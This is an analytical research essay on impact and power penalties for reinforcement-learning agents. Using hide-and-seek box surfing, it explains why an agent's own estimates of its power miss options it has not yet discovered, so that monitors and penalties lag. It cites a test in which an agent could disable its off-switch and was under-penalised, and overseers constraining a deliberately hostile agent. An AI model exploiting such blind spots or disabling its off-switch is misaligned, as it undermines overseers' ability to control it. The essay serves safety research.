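This example uses a single auxiliary goal, "be inside the fort", and omits the scaling. If the seeker fetches the box now, its true chance of getting in is 0.9. If it waits a step, the chance falls to 0.2 because time is running out. The seeker has not yet discovered a way into the fort, so it estimates both chances as zero.

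| | Empowerment | Value of fetching | Value of waiting | Penalty for fetching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 4 bits | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Estimates before discovery | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimates after discovery | 4 bits | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

When the seeker makes the discovery, its estimated empowerment doubles and the penalty jumps from 0 to 0.7, although it has had the power since the first game and the arena, the box and its body are unchanged. Anyone who used these estimates to monitor the agent would see what looked like a sudden gain in power and might look for something it had just acquired.

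Adding more auxiliary goals would not necessarily make the agent's estimate of its power more accurate. If the seeker has not yet learned that it can ride boxes, its estimates will be too low for every goal that riding would help it reach.

The penalty also depends on how much time is left before the deadline. With plenty left, the seeker could fetch the box one step later, so the two true values would be almost equal and even a fully informed penalty would be close to zero. Turner and colleagues found this weakness in a test where an agent could disable its off-switch. Because the agent could still disable the switch after waiting a step, the comparison gave a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with being switched off would have given 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Their remedy uses a model to look several steps ahead, and that model must again contain the option.

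Proposals to protect people's power have the same problem. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system use a world model to calculate people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and preserve that ability. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scores a person's empowerment over everything they could do, however unlikely they are to do it. But a model that omits box surfing would rate a hider in a fort as almost certain to stay hidden, missing the threat from a loose box.

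### When the missing penalty does harm

An incorrect penalty of zero may do little harm at first, because a seeker that knows no way into the fort has no reason to fetch a box for that purpose. It becomes harmful if the policy learns the option before the auxiliary values reflect it. Suppose fetching the box earns 0.5 more task reward than waiting, and λ is 1. Fetching is worse than waiting by 0.2 with the correct penalty but better by 0.5 with a penalty of zero, so training with the zero penalty reinforces fetching.

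The auxiliary values can lag even when the agent learns them from the same games. The model-free algorithm in *Conservative Agency* updates each estimate from the one for the next step. If surfing takes ten steps and only arrival in the fort earns the auxiliary reward, the first completed ride changes only the estimate for the last step. The estimate for fetching the box doesn't change until about the tenth ride.

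Ten rides is a short delay if the option spreads slowly. In the earlier amplification example, the agent completes the option thousands of times before it becomes common, so the auxiliary values have plenty of time to adjust, provided the designers are still training them.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) stopped training the auxiliary values before the agent had finished learning. They tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves among patterns of living cells that grow and die by fixed rules. In the standard set-up, the agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a network learned to summarise what the agent saw as a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the auxiliary values over the next million steps. The researchers then froze it while the agent trained on the penalised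 reward for 3.9 million steps. If the agent had discovered a new option during this last stage, the frozen network could have estimated its value correctly only by generalising from its earlier training. The researchers suggest training the second network and the agent together in future work.

### Learning from wider exploration

One response is to learn the auxiliary values from much broader experience than the task provides. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps before it began to favour actions with high penalised reward. The paper's grid worlds had only dozens of situations, so random actions could cover them thoroughly. The paper also proves that the penalty converges to its correct value, but the proof assumes unlimited exploration, so it does not show how long convergence takes.

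Random exploration is much less promising in hide-and-seek, where surfing takes a long series of correct moves. A search method such as Go-Explore would probably do better. In SafeLife, which has billions of situations, Turner and colleagues describe their learned values as a "stand-in" for the optimal ones.

Auxiliary goals might also lead an agent to an option before the main task does. For instance, a random goal that happened to reward being on top of a moving box would have favoured surfing from the start. This is speculative, and it depends on having such a goal in the set. Some policy would also have to learn to surf before the agent could learn the value of surfing. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine like the tokamak, the exploration could do the damage that the penalty was meant to prevent.

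### A separate, stronger estimator

The designers could instead take the estimates from a different system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the agent's auxiliary values with scores from outside overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for a cautious default. The system raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had deliberately made hostile.

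This penalty works for harm that at least one overseer can recognise in advance. If every overseer gives fetching a box the same score as waiting, the penalty is zero, and raising λ changes nothing. If the scores differ only slightly, a λ large enough to deter fetching would also heavily penalise ordinary moves. Suppose the scores for fetching and waiting differ by 0.01, while those for an ordinary useful move and waiting differ by 0.2. Cancelling a gain of 0.5 from fetching would take a λ of 50, and every ordinary move would then carry a penalty of 10.

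An estimator with more information may still miss the option. The hide-and-seek critic received information about the whole arena, but it estimated reward under a policy that did not yet include box surfing. The attainable-utility penalty requires the value of acting as well as possible, and full information about positions does not provide that value.

A more capable estimator could supply what the agent's own estimate misses. A network trained on hide-and-seek agents that had already learned to surf on boxes could include the value of surfing in its estimates for new agents from their first game. By then, though, the designers would know about surfing and could change the physics. The most capable agent in an environment has no such predecessor. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews an older idea for that situation, in which a limited agent uses its model of a superior agent to guess what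 an ideal agent would estimate. The limited agent may then conclude that a better reasoner would see more options, but it still cannot tell that surfing on a box is one of them.

### Allowing for uncertainty

An agent could also increase the penalty wherever its estimates are unreliable, but unreliable estimates are hard to detect. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a proof using a task with three possible first actions. The agent's model predicts that all three lead to a dead end. The agent always takes the first, which does lead to one, so the model is never wrong about anything the agent experiences. But the third action is certain to lead to a reward. More episodes under the same policy will never expose the error, so a measure of uncertainty based on prediction errors stays at zero.

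Counting how often the agent has tried each action would flag the third one, but in a large environment it would also flag a huge number of harmless actions the agent has never tried.

A Bayesian agent, which spreads its belief over several possible worlds, can do better if one of those worlds contains the option. Suppose the seeker gives a 10 per cent chance to a world where it can ride boxes and the values from the example apply. Its average estimates are then 0.09 for fetching and 0.02 for waiting, so the penalty is 0.07, a tenth of what it should be. A more cautious rule would use the largest penalty in any world with at least a 5 per cent chance, which here is the full 0.7.

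The accuracy of an agent's estimate of its own power depends on whether its hypotheses include the true environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) assumes in its theory that they do, and lists this as an idealisation. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses agents that cannot represent the true environment. Such an agent can settle on a wrong model and keep it however much data its own policy generates.

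The cautious rule also penalises every other odd manoeuvre that might work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that such penalties can leave an agent either doing nothing or insufficiently restrained, with little middle ground. It suggests treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. This may not be enough for an unforeseen option. If asked, the hide-and-seek team would probably have let a seeker drag a box to a locked ramp, since they thought the ramps were out of play.

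### When the penalty discourages exploration

A power penalty might also prevent a discovery by making the agent explore less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses keeping a policy close to its starting point and stopping training early, two common restrictions with this effect. Both limit what the agent learns about its environment and how useful it can become. Stopping the hide-and-seek run at ramp defence would have prevented surfing, but surfing would have remained available to any agent that trained longer.

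In SafeLife, the agent's behaviour depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. When Turner and colleagues raised the final λ above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving. At their standard setting of 0.1, it earned at least as much reward as an unpenalised agent on three of four tasks. On two of those, it learned so efficiently that they suspect the penalty was guiding it toward the task.

A moderate attainable-utility penalty would probably not have stopped the seekers from finding box surfing, because it is small for actions that are easy to undo, such as dragging a loose box. If the penalty did delay the discovery, the designers would also learn about the flaw later, perhaps only after they had deployed the agent.

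### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested a power penalty on an agent that discovers an unforeseen option late in training. The SafeLife study comes closest, because its agents kept learning for millions of steps after the auxiliary values were frozen. But it measured damage to patterns of green cells, a side effect the researchers had chosen in advance. The penalised agent caused 39 per cent of the unpenalised agent's level of that damage on one task and about three quarters on another. The study reports no new option that the frozen network failed to account for.

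Hide-and-seek would suit the experiment, since its code is public and researchers know roughly when surfing appears. At first, they could record the penalty without applying it. One network could learn the auxiliary values up to the ramp-defence stage and then stay frozen, a second could keep learning, and a third could learn from agents that already surf. At regular intervals, the researchers would place a seeker beside a locked ramp and a loose box, with little time left, and compare the penalty for fetching the box under each network. If the second network's penalty rose toward the third's only after surfing had become common, it would have risen too late to prevent surfing.
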